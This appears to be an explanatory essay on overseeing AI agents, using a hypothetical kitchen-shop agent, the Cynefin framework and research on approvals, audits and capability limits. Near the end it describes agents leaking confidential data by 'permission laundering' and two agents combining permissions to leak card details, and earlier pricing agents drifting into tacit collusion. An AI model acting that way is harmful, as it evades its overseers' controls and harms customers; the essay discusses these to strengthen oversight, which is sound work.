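# Overseeing AI agents in complex and chaotic situations

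## What overseeing an AI agent involves, and the question about prediction

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that turns a goal into a plan and uses tools to carry it out over many steps. For example, an agent with access to a shop's payment system can issue a refund rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. Because agents change things such as files, bookings and bank balances, the people who use them also have to oversee them. Oversight means watching, limiting, correcting and stopping an agent, either directly or through systems people set up. People usually decide beforehand which actions the agent may take, which ones need approval and what counts as failure. To decide this, they need some idea of what the actions will cause, and the dispute is over what happens when nobody can have any idea of the effects until afterwards.

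### How a goal becomes actions

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and note that two leading developers still stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. The difference is fairly small for oversight, because under both definitions the user lets the agent choose the steps as well as carry them out.

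Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In the paper's example, an employee asks the agent to file receipts from a business trip, and the model breaks the request into steps: transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, pick a category, and submit the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, which the plan did not cover. The agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy. If the employee agrees, it works the policy into the plan and carries on. The plan may therefore change a good deal during a task, so approving it at the start does not amount to approving the final version.

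IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that can decide how to search every file but cannot write to any of them has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

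*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The gap can arise early, when the model misreads the goal, or late, when the plan is sound but a tool is broken.

### An agent in charge of a shop

For example, the owner of an online kitchen equipment shop has put an agent in charge of running it day to day and told it to keep customers satisfied and the business profitable. The agent has four jobs.

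The agent handles a shop's refunds. When a customer returns a kettle within thirty days, the shop's policy entitles them to a refund. The agent pays it, and the effect of the payment is easy to predict.

The agent also has to move the shop's customer and order records from an old database to a new one. A mistake could lose orders, and the owner probably couldn't predict which mistakes would do so. An engineer could predict most of them, given a few days to study both systems and rehearse the move on a copy.

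The shop's agent also sets prices, and rival shops run agents too. When this shop's agent cuts the price of a kettle by 5%, the rival agents respond to the cut and it responds to them. The result might be a price war, little change, or even higher prices at all the shops. IMDA warns that pricing agents at different companies could observe each other and converge on higher prices without any instruction to collude. The owner probably couldn't predict which of these would happen, however much they studied the situation beforehand.

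Sometimes the shop breaks. On a Saturday evening the checkout stops responding, some customers pay twice, and orders vanish. Several faults may be causing this at once, possibly including the agent's own attempts at repair. The shop loses sales every minute, so the owner has no time to find the causes.

The same agent, perhaps with the same permissions, does all of these jobs. The jobs differ in how much anyone can know about an action's effects, and how soon.

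### What counts as human oversight

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the report, develops the seminar's work into a fuller framework. It describes oversight as deliberate, often spread over several people and levels of an organisation, and effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person assigned to approve an AI system's actions is not providing effective oversight if they prevent no harm.

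The Dagstuhl report names four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must be able to find out what is relevant in the situation (epistemic access), be able to change what the system does (causal power), control themselves well enough to act on what they see (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

Epistemic access requires prediction. Gaube and colleagues say that overseers must be aware of, among other things, the available interventions and their "likely consequences". The overseer therefore has to predict both what the agent's action will cause and what stopping or correcting the agent will cause. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact, and suggest that such systems might need containment, with guardrails in place before deployment. Containment means limits that keep the effects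 of an agent's action within a known boundary. This may well be good advice, but it still requires someone to know beforehand where the boundary should be.

### Four places where oversight can act

People can oversee an AI agent by setting limits before it starts, approving individual actions, watching the run and interrupting it, or auditing the results afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who oversaw agents at similar stages by configuring them in advance, planning with them, monitoring them and reviewing what they had done. Accounts of what overseers do are rare, which makes the study useful, but 12 of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' own employer, so the findings may partly reflect one company's habits.

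**Limits set beforehand.** The shop's owner might cap refunds at £100 each or withhold permission to delete records. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and enforcing this with access controls instead of relying on written instructions to the model. Setting limits takes a lot of foresight, because the owner has to judge whole classes of action before any case has come up. But the owner does not always need to forecast what will happen, because a bound on the worst case is sometimes enough. If the agent can pay at most £100 per refund and make at most 50 refunds a day, the owner can lose at most £5,000 a day on refunds, whatever the agent does. A 5% cap on price changes does not bound losses in this way, because it limits the shop's own price changes but not how rivals respond.

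Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, shows how a business can sort actions in advance. It scored each type of internal IT ticket by the severity of a mistake, the reversibility of the action and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to regular audits. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This seems sensible for tickets, because one password reset is much like another. Price changes are harder to score by type, because a cut that would go unnoticed in March could start a price war in November.

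**Approval of single actions.** The overseer judges one proposed action in circumstances that already exist. They still have to forecast its effects, which is easier than forecasting those of a general rule, but they must do so from whatever the approval request displays. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it. The shop's owner could approve "move the customer records" without seeing that one command names the wrong table.

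Oversight gets harder as agents take more actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at chosen points, in proportion to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. How many points to choose is an open problem. People approve mechanically when they get too many prompts, but if they get too few, a prompt may come after an irreversible step, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes. To address this, Anthropic lets users of its coding product approve a whole plan at once, which spares them repeated prompts but requires them to predict further ahead.

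Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also assumes that somebody can identify them. Deleting the only copy of the order records is clearly irreversible, but whether a price cut is reversible depends on whether rivals return to their old prices when the shop does.

**Watching and interrupting.** An overseer can let the agent act and watch for signs of trouble. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which cues accumulate until they warrant stepping in. A cue helps only if it appears early enough before the failure for the overseer to act. Experienced users seem to move toward this approach. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an account of Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, reports that they check fewer individual actions than novices do but interrupt more often. Digital Watch attributes this to a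 more refined sense of when to step in. They may also interrupt more because an agent that no longer stops for approval gives them more occasions to do so.

The overseer still has to predict the effects of the interruption itself. If the owner halts the database move halfway, some orders will be in the old system and some in the new, which may be worse than letting it finish. The Dagstuhl participants who worked on self-driving cars asked whether a "safe state" for the vehicle exists, and whether an overseer can always enforce it. Similarly, in a discussion of law, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not be effective for agents that take irreversible actions.

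As a partial remedy, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces the causal dependencies among an agent's planned actions. When a person holds one action for review, the software suspends only the actions that depend on it and lets the others run. This should help with the database, where the dependencies are within the plan. The software can't trace the rivals' reactions to a price, because they aren't part of the plan.

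**Audit afterwards.** An auditor reviews the agent's actions after they have had their effects, so the auditor doesn't have to predict those effects but does have to work out what caused them. This can be hard even with complete records. If sales fall in the week after the agent cuts a price, its log will show the cut but not why sales fell. Audit also comes too late to prevent the harm it finds. It can still help people repair the damage, where possible, and learn lessons for the future, though these apply only if later situations are similar enough.

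### The question

Does oversight fail when the effects of an agent's actions can be known only afterwards, or not at all? Limits and approvals seem most likely to fail, since both depend on judgements people make before the agent acts, though the refund cap shows that a limit can sometimes work without a forecast. Critics of oversight fixed in advance propose that overseers instead run small, recoverable trials, watch what happens and adjust. Current guidance already partly reflects this approach. IMDA accepts that "not all risks can be anticipated upfront" and recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. The question therefore has two parts: whether oversight fixed in advance fails in such situations, and whether oversight by trial does any better.

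Three bodies of work are relevant to this question. The first is the Cynefin framework, which the management researcher Dave Snowden began at IBM around 1999 while studying how organisations handle knowledge. It classifies situations as clear, complicated, complex or chaotic, according to how people can know cause and effect in them.

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. The psychologist Gary Klein helped found it in the 1980s. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes how Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed firefighters and chess grandmasters and found that they did not list options and compare them.

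Sensemaking is how people build and revise an account of events as they unfold. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick did much to establish it as a subject. He studied how organisations interpret confusing events, including a 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed most of the crew sent to fight it.

All three were developed for people and organisations, and applying them to AI agents is an inference that has to be tested. A fire commander sees the fire directly and can compare it with years of earlier fires, while the overseer of an agent mostly sees logs and summaries, and the developer may replace the underlying model next month. An agent can also make thousands of changes in the weeks a manager might wait to see how one department responds to a single change. The overseer of an agent does have one advantage over the people in these studies. The shop's owner can rehearse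 the agent on a copy of the shop as often as they like, although that copy cannot include the shop's rivals.

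## Clear, complicated, complex and chaotic situations

Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in), Snowden's framework for sorting situations, takes its name from the Welsh word for habitat. Kurtz and Snowden set it out in detail in *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), when both worked at IBM, and called the situations known, knowable, complex and chaotic. Snowden and Boone presented it to readers of Harvard Business Review in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (2007), renaming the known situations "simple" and the knowable ones "complicated". Snowden has since replaced "simple" with "obvious" and then "clear".

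### The assumption of order

Kurtz and Snowden think managers unconsciously assume that underlying relationships link cause and effect in human affairs, and that people can discover and verify them. If that were always true, anyone who studied past behaviour for long enough could work out the best practice for the future.

They accept that the assumption holds in many places, but argue that a lack of order is sometimes inherent in the situation and not the result of poor investigation or a small budget. They are equally critical of popular business books that treat everything as complex.

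In one of their examples, a group of graduates of West Point, the US military academy, had to run playtime at a kindergarten. They had time to prepare, so they set objectives and wrote backup plans, and the result was chaos. Experienced teachers let the children play freely at first, then step in to encourage the patterns they like and break up the ones they don't. The teachers' practice with small children, which the graduates lacked, could also explain the difference.

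### The four kinds of situation

| Situation | Cause and effect | Recommended steps | Control from the centre | Links among the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Plain to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond | Strong | Weak |
| Complicated | Open to analysis or expertise before acting | Sense, analyse, respond | Strong | Strong |
| Complex | Traceable only afterwards | Probe, sense, respond | Weak | Strong |
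| Chaotic | No usable link in the time available | Act, sense, respond | Weak | Weak |

Snowden and Boone's example of a clear situation is a loan payment that falls short. An employee notices the shortfall (sense), checks the loan documents to see how the lender treats partial payments (categorise) and applies the terms (respond). A complicated situation may have several good answers, and finding one takes an expert. For example, a driver can hear the engine knocking but needs a mechanic to find the cause.

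Snowden and Boone compare a complicated situation to a Ferrari and a complex one to the Brazilian rainforest. A good mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged. When a species dies out in the forest or a farm diverts a stream, everything else adjusts. Since analysis can't settle what will happen in a complex situation, they advise starting with a probe, a small intervention made to learn how the situation responds.

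Kurtz and Snowden warn of "retrospective coherence". Once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, but many other patterns could have settled and would have looked just as logical. If the shop's price cut starts a price war in November, an economist's convincing explanation in December would be poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the price war in October.

In a chaotic situation, there is no time to probe patiently. Snowden and Boone's example is 11 September 2001. The leader acts first to restore some order, then looks for what is stable and what isn't, and then tries to turn the situation into a complex one. Like a probe, the first action comes before the leader understands the situation, but its purpose is to stop the damage rather than to learn.

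In a fifth state, called disorder or confusion, nobody knows which of the four kinds applies. Kurtz and Snowden observed that people then pull the situation towards the kind they are best at handling. Those who like stability write rules, experts ask for more research, politicians widen their contacts, and would-be dictators take control. Snowden and Boone advise breaking the situation into parts and sorting each part into one of the four kinds.

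Their best case for doing so is Palatine, a suburb of Chicago where seven people were murdered in a restaurant in January 1993. The deputy police chief, Walter Gasior, faced all four kinds of situation at once. He had to calm the first panic through the media (chaotic), keep the department's routine work going (clear), call in experts (complicated) and reassure a frightened town over the following weeks (complex).

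### Constraints, and the fall from clear to chaotic

A constraint is anything that narrows what the members of a system can do. Snowden and Boone say that in ordered systems, which cover clear and complicated situations, the system constrains its members. In complex systems, the members and the system constrain each other, and in chaotic ones there are no constraints.

Later accounts of Cynefin name the constraints. Clear situations have fixed constraints, which prescribe both the actions and their order. Complicated situations have governing constraints, which work more like policies and leave experts some discretion. Complex situations have enabling constraints, which let a system function without controlling all of it. eBay, which Snowden and Boone discuss, is an example. Its founders set a few rules, such as paying on time and describing goods honestly, and left buyers and sellers to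 police each other through ratings.

The last two columns of the table come from an earlier version of this idea. Kurtz and Snowden compared how strongly a central director controls the parts, for example through procedures or blueprints, with how strongly the parts connect to each other. In clear situations, the centre provides nearly all the coordination and the parts hardly interact. This suggests why a clear situation can fail so badly. When the central procedure stops working, the parts have no links strong enough to hold them together.

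Kurtz and Snowden call this fall from clear to chaotic "asymmetric collapse". A routine works for so long that people notice only what they expect to see, until the system breaks. Snowden and Boone say that complacency caused by success is the most common cause of collapse into chaos. They recommend giving staff a channel, anonymous if necessary, to warn that a routine has stopped working.

In the shop, the agent might pay refunds correctly for two years, by which time nobody reads the refund log. Then the payment company changes its software and each refund goes out twice, which the owner may not notice until the account is empty.

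Kurtz and Snowden go further and claim that the longer a stable period lasts, the more likely it is to collapse. They support this with historical examples such as the trial of Galileo. This may be true of some organisations, but many routines run for decades without collapsing, and a list of collapses can't show how common such lasting routines are.

### Hard to analyse, unpredictable and mathematically chaotic

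People use the words "complex" and "chaotic" for three properties that have little to do with each other.

A problem can be **hard to analyse** because it has so many causes, even if someone understands every one of them. The statistician Simon French (2012), in *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis*, puts very large computer models in this group, because they encode relationships that people already understand and the difficulty is computing the result. In Cynefin's terms, such problems are usually complicated. The shop's database move is one, and more engineers or more computing would help.

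An outcome is **unpredictable in principle** when no amount of study beforehand would settle it. For example, rivals' responses to a price cut depend on what they learn from the cut and on each other's responses, none of which has happened yet. Snowden and Boone describe complex systems as unpredictable in this way because their conditions keep changing, so hindsight does not lead to foresight. More computing would help only a little in predicting such outcomes.

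A system is **mathematically chaotic** when it follows a fixed rule with no randomness in it, and yet tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A standard example is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and turns it into a new one:

x' = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289, and so on. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.2 and calculates without rounding will get the same numbers.

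A change of variable shows why small errors grow so quickly. If we write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle, the rule gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x also doubles on average, though it grows by more at some steps and less at others. After n steps, a small error has grown by a factor of about 2ⁿ, until it is as large as the whole range. Since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, an error of one millionth grows to roughly the size of the whole range in about 20 steps.

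For example, suppose two runs start at 0.2 and 0.200001. After ten steps they are still close, at about 0.148 and 0.149, but after 20 steps they are at about 0.82 and 0.03. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely keeps predictions accurate for only about ten more steps, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

Some of the map's behavior is predictable. The next few values are easy to calculate, x always stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting value, x is above 0.5 half the time in the long run.

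The emergencies Snowden and Boone describe are very different from chaos in the logistic map. An observer of the map knows the rule perfectly and lacks only a precise starting value. The officials in New York on 11 September had no rule to apply, didn't know what was happening or what would come next, and had no time to find out. The map is also fully constrained, since each value allows exactly one next value, whereas a chaotic situation in Cynefin has no effective constraints. Finally, decisive action can calm an emergency, but changing the value of x in the map almost always just starts another erratic run.

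In The Cynefin Co's *The chaos word* (2024), Snowden writes that he had thought the meaning of "chaos" was clear but "may have been overconfident", and that the debate over the name will probably never end. He defines chaos as a state without effective constraints, which makes it a type of randomness. When people fall into it by accident, he writes, it is always temporary, because somebody soon imposes order. He says Mumbai's traffic, which strangers call chaotic, does not fit this definition because the drivers are so closely connected that they adjust around a pedestrian who walks straight across the road.

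In the same post, Snowden also adds to the confusion by describing part of the chaotic domain as close to "deterministic chaos". He has in mind people who each give a judgement without consulting the others, as when a crowd guesses the number of jelly beans in a jar. But the dictionary definition of mathematical chaos that he quotes requires deterministic laws and widely diverging outcomes from small initial changes. Independent guesses have neither, and are closer to statistical noise. He keeps the ideas further apart in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*, where he says that complexity theory "is different from deterministic chaos".

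### Sorting the shop's four jobs

The shop seems to have one job of each kind, though a reasonable person could dispute each classification. Refunds seem clear, the database move complicated, pricing complex and the Saturday outage chaotic.

Refunding one kettle is a clear situation. But if the shop refunds generously for a year, customers may learn to order three kettles and return two, and nobody could predict how many customers will. So the refund policy is arguably complex even though each refund is clear. Kemell, Ventilä and colleagues (2019) met the same difficulty in *Amidst Uncertainty* when they sorted the decisions of a software start-up. Deciding to look for funding was simple, but securing it could be anything from simple to chaotic.

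The database move isn't complex just because it baffles the owner. Kurtz and Snowden say that "known" means known to the organisation or to society. An employee may not know the company's policy on travel to Iceland, but the matter is still known, because the company has a policy the employee can look up. The database move may even be clear to a contractor who has done the same job fifty times. But if the shop's staff have built their own working habits around the old database, how they will take to the new one is probably a complex matter.

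Pricing becomes complicated if the rival agents follow a fixed rule, such as always matching the lowest price on the market. An analyst who discovered the rule could calculate the effect of a 5% cut. Kemell and colleagues class the start-up's choice between pricing models as complicated. However, the shop's rivals may not keep to the rule once someone begins to exploit it.

The outage is chaotic for an owner who is losing sales every minute, but an engineer at the payment company might recognise the double charges immediately. By Sunday afternoon, the same faults may be only complicated for the owner too, because the shop is closed and the owner has time to search the logs for the causes.

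### In the world or in the observer's knowledge?

These disputes raise the question of whether a situation is complex in itself or only to a particular observer. Kurtz and Snowden say that some situations lack order however well anyone investigates them, which makes complexity a property of the situation itself. But they also say that the framework is about perception and understanding, not "objective" reality.

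One of Kurtz and Snowden's examples supports the view that the kind of situation depends on the observer. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy received two letters from the Soviets in quick succession, one conciliatory and one hard-line. Kurtz and Snowden say the senders probably saw a complex situation, because they knew the politics behind the letters. Kennedy could think of no sensible reason for sending both, so for him the situation was chaotic. It became complex for him too when linguists studied the same letters and concluded that different people had written them.

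French is more decisive in a later paper, *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025), which treats the categories as a way to sort people's knowledge of cause and effect. A new disease such as BSE ("mad cow" disease) may begin as chaotic for scientists, who can barely tell which events belong together. With study it becomes complex, then knowable and perhaps eventually known.

The two readings lead to different advice for overseers. If pricing is complex in itself, the owner should at some point stop paying for forecasts and rely on limits and small trials. They should also be suspicious of any expert who claims to know what rivals will do. If pricing is complex only to the owner, they should first ask who knows more. The company that sells pricing agents to half the market may know well how those agents respond to a price cut. The owner then also has less of an excuse when things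 go wrong, because they could have asked.

Neither reading fits all four kinds. Whether a situation is chaotic depends on the time available, so that category has to be relative to an observer. Pricing is probably a mixture, because someone else knows some of what the owner doesn't, but nobody knows how the rivals will react to each other, since that hasn't happened yet. The distinction can also matter less than it seems. The logistic map, for example, is unpredictable only because the observer doesn't know the exact starting value, but no realistic measurement would make it predictable for long.

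The owner could get some evidence by asking several analysts to forecast the results of past price cuts without telling them what happened. If the forecasts agree and are correct, the job is more complicated than complex. If the forecasts vary widely, the job may be complex, or the owner may have picked the wrong analysts.

### When people sort a situation wrongly

French's main examples of misjudged situations are large emergencies. He argues that the early phase of the Chernobyl accident was knowable. Scientists understood the physics, although they were very unsure how much radioactive material had escaped and where it had gone. The authorities kept treating the aftermath as a technical problem of radiation protection after it had also become a social one, and neglected the social and cultural harm. The affected communities came to reject nearly all the protective measures. Things improved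 when later projects, such as ETHOS, involved the local population. French sees the same mistake at Three Mile Island and after Hurricane Katrina.

These cases are persuasive about what went wrong, but they are weaker evidence for the framework because French sorted them after he knew how they had turned out. If people call an emergency complex because the expert response failed, it is circular to conclude that expert responses fail in complex emergencies. One could also fairly describe Chernobyl without Cynefin, by saying that the authorities ignored half of the harm.

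Snowden and Boone discuss Palatine in a similar way. They say that if Gasior had treated the town's fear as a simple matter, he might have told people to carry on, which would have reassured nobody. If he had treated it as complicated, he might have brought in experts to declare the town safe and lost residents' trust. Instead, he held a forum for residents. That sounds like good policing, though nobody knows how the other approaches would have worked.

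People pay less attention to the opposite mistake, treating a simpler task as complex. The owner could experiment with refunds when the shop's policy already settles what each customer should get. Worse, they could test the database move on live orders when a rehearsal on a copy would have revealed the same faults. So treating every task as complex is not a cautious default.

People are likely to misclassify situations for several reasons. Snowden and Boone say leaders who always ask for condensed information are especially prone to mistake a situation for a simple one. This is a worry for anyone overseeing an AI agent, because overseers mostly see summaries of what it did. Stress adds to the problem. *Leading in Uncertainty*, from the Canada School of Public Service, warns that leaders become more likely to fall back on their default response as uncertainty and stress increase.

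Sorting a situation involves predicting how it will behave. An owner who files refunds under "clear" is predicting that the next thousand will go like the last thousand. If the owner sorts every job once and never changes the oversight that follows from it, a mistake in the sorting will carry over into all of that oversight. Kurtz and Snowden partly allow for this. They have each group build the framework afresh from its own cases and draw the boundaries last, and they train people to notice when a situation is approaching a boundary.

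### The critics, and French's defence

Critics have complained that Cynefin's terms are ambiguous, that it lacks a rigorous foundation and that it has too few categories.

The framework's own literature readily supports the complaint about ambiguity. Snowden and Boone's first example of a complex situation is the Apollo 13 rescue, in which experts on the ground had to devise a fix from the materials the astronauts had on board. The experts did not know at the start what would work, but they had the same materials and could test a solution before the astronauts used it. By Snowden and Boone's definitions, that looks more like a complicated situation. French, who supports the framework, advises "probing actions" in chaotic situations, although the framework prescribes probing for complex ones.

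Kurtz and Snowden acknowledged in 2003 that they were still working out how to separate what exists from what people know. They also said that the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on how its users understand situations and make decisions. That is reasonable for a discussion tool, but the tool can still be tested, because if it improves decisions, somebody should be able to measure the improvement.

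In *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, the management writer Bob Emiliani adds a category called "Closed" to account for power within institutions. This is relevant to oversight because an overseer may understand exactly what an agent is about to cause but have no authority to stop it, and none of Cynefin's original categories describes that situation.

The most serious gap is in testing whether people get better results when they follow the sequence of steps the framework recommends for each kind of situation. The framework's users often assume that they do. *Tool 21*, a guide for facilitators from Wageningen University & Research, says without offering evidence that methods suited to obvious and complicated situations "will fail" in complex and chaotic ones.

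French values Cynefin as an aid to conversation, though he doesn't claim that it lets people say anything they couldn't say without it. He dismissed it when he first heard Snowden present it, because he saw little advantage over the usual division of decisions into strategic, tactical and operational. Using it in discussions changed his mind. In workshops he sketches the framework on a flipchart and asks clients to place their problems on it. He says the discussion that follows has always been enlightening, and that it helps clients see why their favourite method may not suit the problem.

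He also used Cynefin to argue that methods for predicting human error in industrial systems focus on the wrong kind of situation. By his account, human behaviour plays a part in about 75% of system failures. The methods mostly model simple tasks done in sequence, but the failures tend to begin with rare and unexpected events that call for problem-solving.

All this is good evidence that the framework helps people talk about a problem. But a company that used the categories to decide which of an agent's actions need approval would also need different people to sort the same action into the same category, and the recommended response for each category to work better than the alternatives.

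### A test on a start-up

Kemell and colleagues provide some evidence on the first of these points. They tested the common claim that software start-ups work in chaos. One of the researchers founded a start-up in Finland that planned to replace business cards with a wristband. The founder recorded every decision in a video diary from April to October 2018. The founder and a second researcher independently sorted the 136 decisions, and a third helped settle the disagreements that remained.

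The researchers classed 63 decisions as simple, 46 as complicated, 21 as complex and none as chaotic. The other six are presumably the ones about personal time, which they discuss under disorder. They conclude that 85% of the decisions could be made with existing good or best practice, which is slightly too high, because simple and complicated decisions make up only 80%.

The result counts against Snowden and Boone's claim that most situations and decisions in organisations are complex. But the count gives ordering a display banner the same weight as deciding how long to continue without funding. The few complex decisions may well have mattered most to whether the company survived.

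How often the two researchers agreed matters more for oversight. They initially put 89 of the 136 decisions (65%) in the same category. If both had sorted at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed on about 35%. So the categories clearly mean something, but two people with the same definitions and diary still disagreed on about a third of the cases. One of them had also lived through the decisions, an advantage an agent's overseer usually lacks.

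The criteria may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers sorted decisions partly by how fast they were to make and how soon their effects appeared, but neither criterion measures how predictable the effects were. A pension contribution, for example, takes decades to show its effect, yet that effect is quite predictable. As the researchers acknowledge, they also used the framework to label past decisions, although it is meant to help people who are still deciding.

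The study did not test whether matching the response to the kind of situation works better. It covered one company and did not compare decisions in which the founder followed the recommended steps with similar decisions in which the founder did not. A proper test would give comparable tasks to two groups of overseers, have only one group match its method to the kind of situation, and compare the harm and the cost.

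## Does oversight fixed in advance break down?

Critics of oversight fixed in advance argue from the nature of complex situations, in which people can trace cause and effect only afterwards. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To settle oversight before an agent acts, people need a list of harmful outcomes and a way to tell which actions lead to them.
2. In a complex situation, nobody can tell beforehand which actions lead to which outcomes.
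3. People give agents work in complex situations.
4. So oversight fixed in advance will miss some harms and block some harmless actions.

The conclusion is modest, because every kind of oversight misses some harms. The critics also have to show that oversight fixed in advance misses so many harms, or such serious ones, that an alternative would do better. The premises are also less certain than they seem.

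### Where oversight relies on prediction

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each event is, and what it will do about it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that most AI regulation follows the same logic. He says this logic assumes that people can list the risks beforehand, that causes lead to effects along stable paths, and that regulation doesn't itself change how the system behaves. The shop's register could easily include refunds to the wrong customer. But somebody would have to think of rival agents learning to follow the shop's prices upwards before the register could include that risk, and even then nobody could say how likely it was.

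Approval rules need similar knowledge, since somebody has to identify the irreversible actions beforehand.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and it relies on prediction in several places. In the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks that may emerge when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a "reasonably foreseeable" way. The provider must identify the oversight measures before putting the system on the market. Overseers must be able to halt the system "in a safe state", which assumes somebody knows which states are safe.

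But Article 14 doesn't rely entirely on prediction. It also requires that overseers be able to detect "unexpected performance" and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. An overseer can use those powers against a harm that nobody foresaw, if they notice it in time and the action is reversible.

Article 14 doesn't apply to any system yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the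 market before its date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the shop, because selling kettles isn't one of the sensitive areas. The agent's provider might still have to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. The provider would then have to specify oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly require the business using the agent to carry them out.

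### Limits that need no forecast

A limit on actions can hold even if nobody can predict outcomes, and this is the best reply to the first premise. The shop's refund cap keeps losses to £5,000 a day whether the agent overpays because of a bug, a fraud or a misread policy. Likewise, an agent with read-only access to the order database can't delete an order, whatever it plans to do.

Such limits can be fine-grained. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026) have the agent write its intended actions as code in the programming language Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. In this code, access to a file or a network is a variable, which they call a capability. Before the code runs, a checker traces which parts hold which capabilities. A part that holds none can't change or send anything, so the agent can analyse confidential data there without leaking it. In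 their experiments, the agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss in task performance, and the checker reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects without needing a theory of why an agent might leak data.

So the first premise is too strong. People who set a limit need to know what they want to protect, and they need to control the routes by which the agent could damage it, but they don't need to predict the agent's actions or their consequences.

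Setting a cap still requires a rough idea of normal business. In the week after Christmas, 80 customers a day might return unwanted kettles, and a cap of 50 refunds a day would turn away 30 legitimate requests. Raising the cap would also raise the possible loss. A daily cap also doesn't stop losses from continuing day after day. At £5,000 a day, the shop could lose £150,000 in 30 days, so somebody still has to notice the problem. But estimating how many refunds the shop needs to pay is usually easier than listing everything that could go wrong with them.

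### Harm built from permitted steps

Limiting each action may not limit their combined effect. Suppose the owner lets the agent cut a price by at most 5% at a time. Ten permitted cuts in a row multiply the price by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, which reduces the price of a £40 kettle to about £24. If the shop pays £28 for each kettle, it loses about £4 on every sale.

The owner can set a price floor of £28 to stop the shop from selling below what it paid, but the floor doesn't prevent a price war that leaves the shop with no profit, or a gradual rise in prices that harms customers.

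Permissions have the same weakness. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential document, summarise text and send messages outside the company. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that it can pass all three permission checks and still leak the document by sending out a summary. They call this "permission laundering". Their remedy is to attach to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could, so no chain of steps can widen the permission. The remedy works only for data whose movements the software can track, and only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

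Checking each agent separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability individually may be able to reach it together. The proof uses an "intentionally minimal" counterexample with three capabilities, where having the first two makes the third possible. For example, one of the shop's agents might be able to read customers' card details but not send anything out, while another can send emails but not read card details. If the two can message each other, they can leak the details. A diagram that links capabilities in pairs can't show this danger, because neither capability leads to the leak without the other. A careful engineer could probably spot a case this simple, but a company with hundreds of agents has many more combinations to check.

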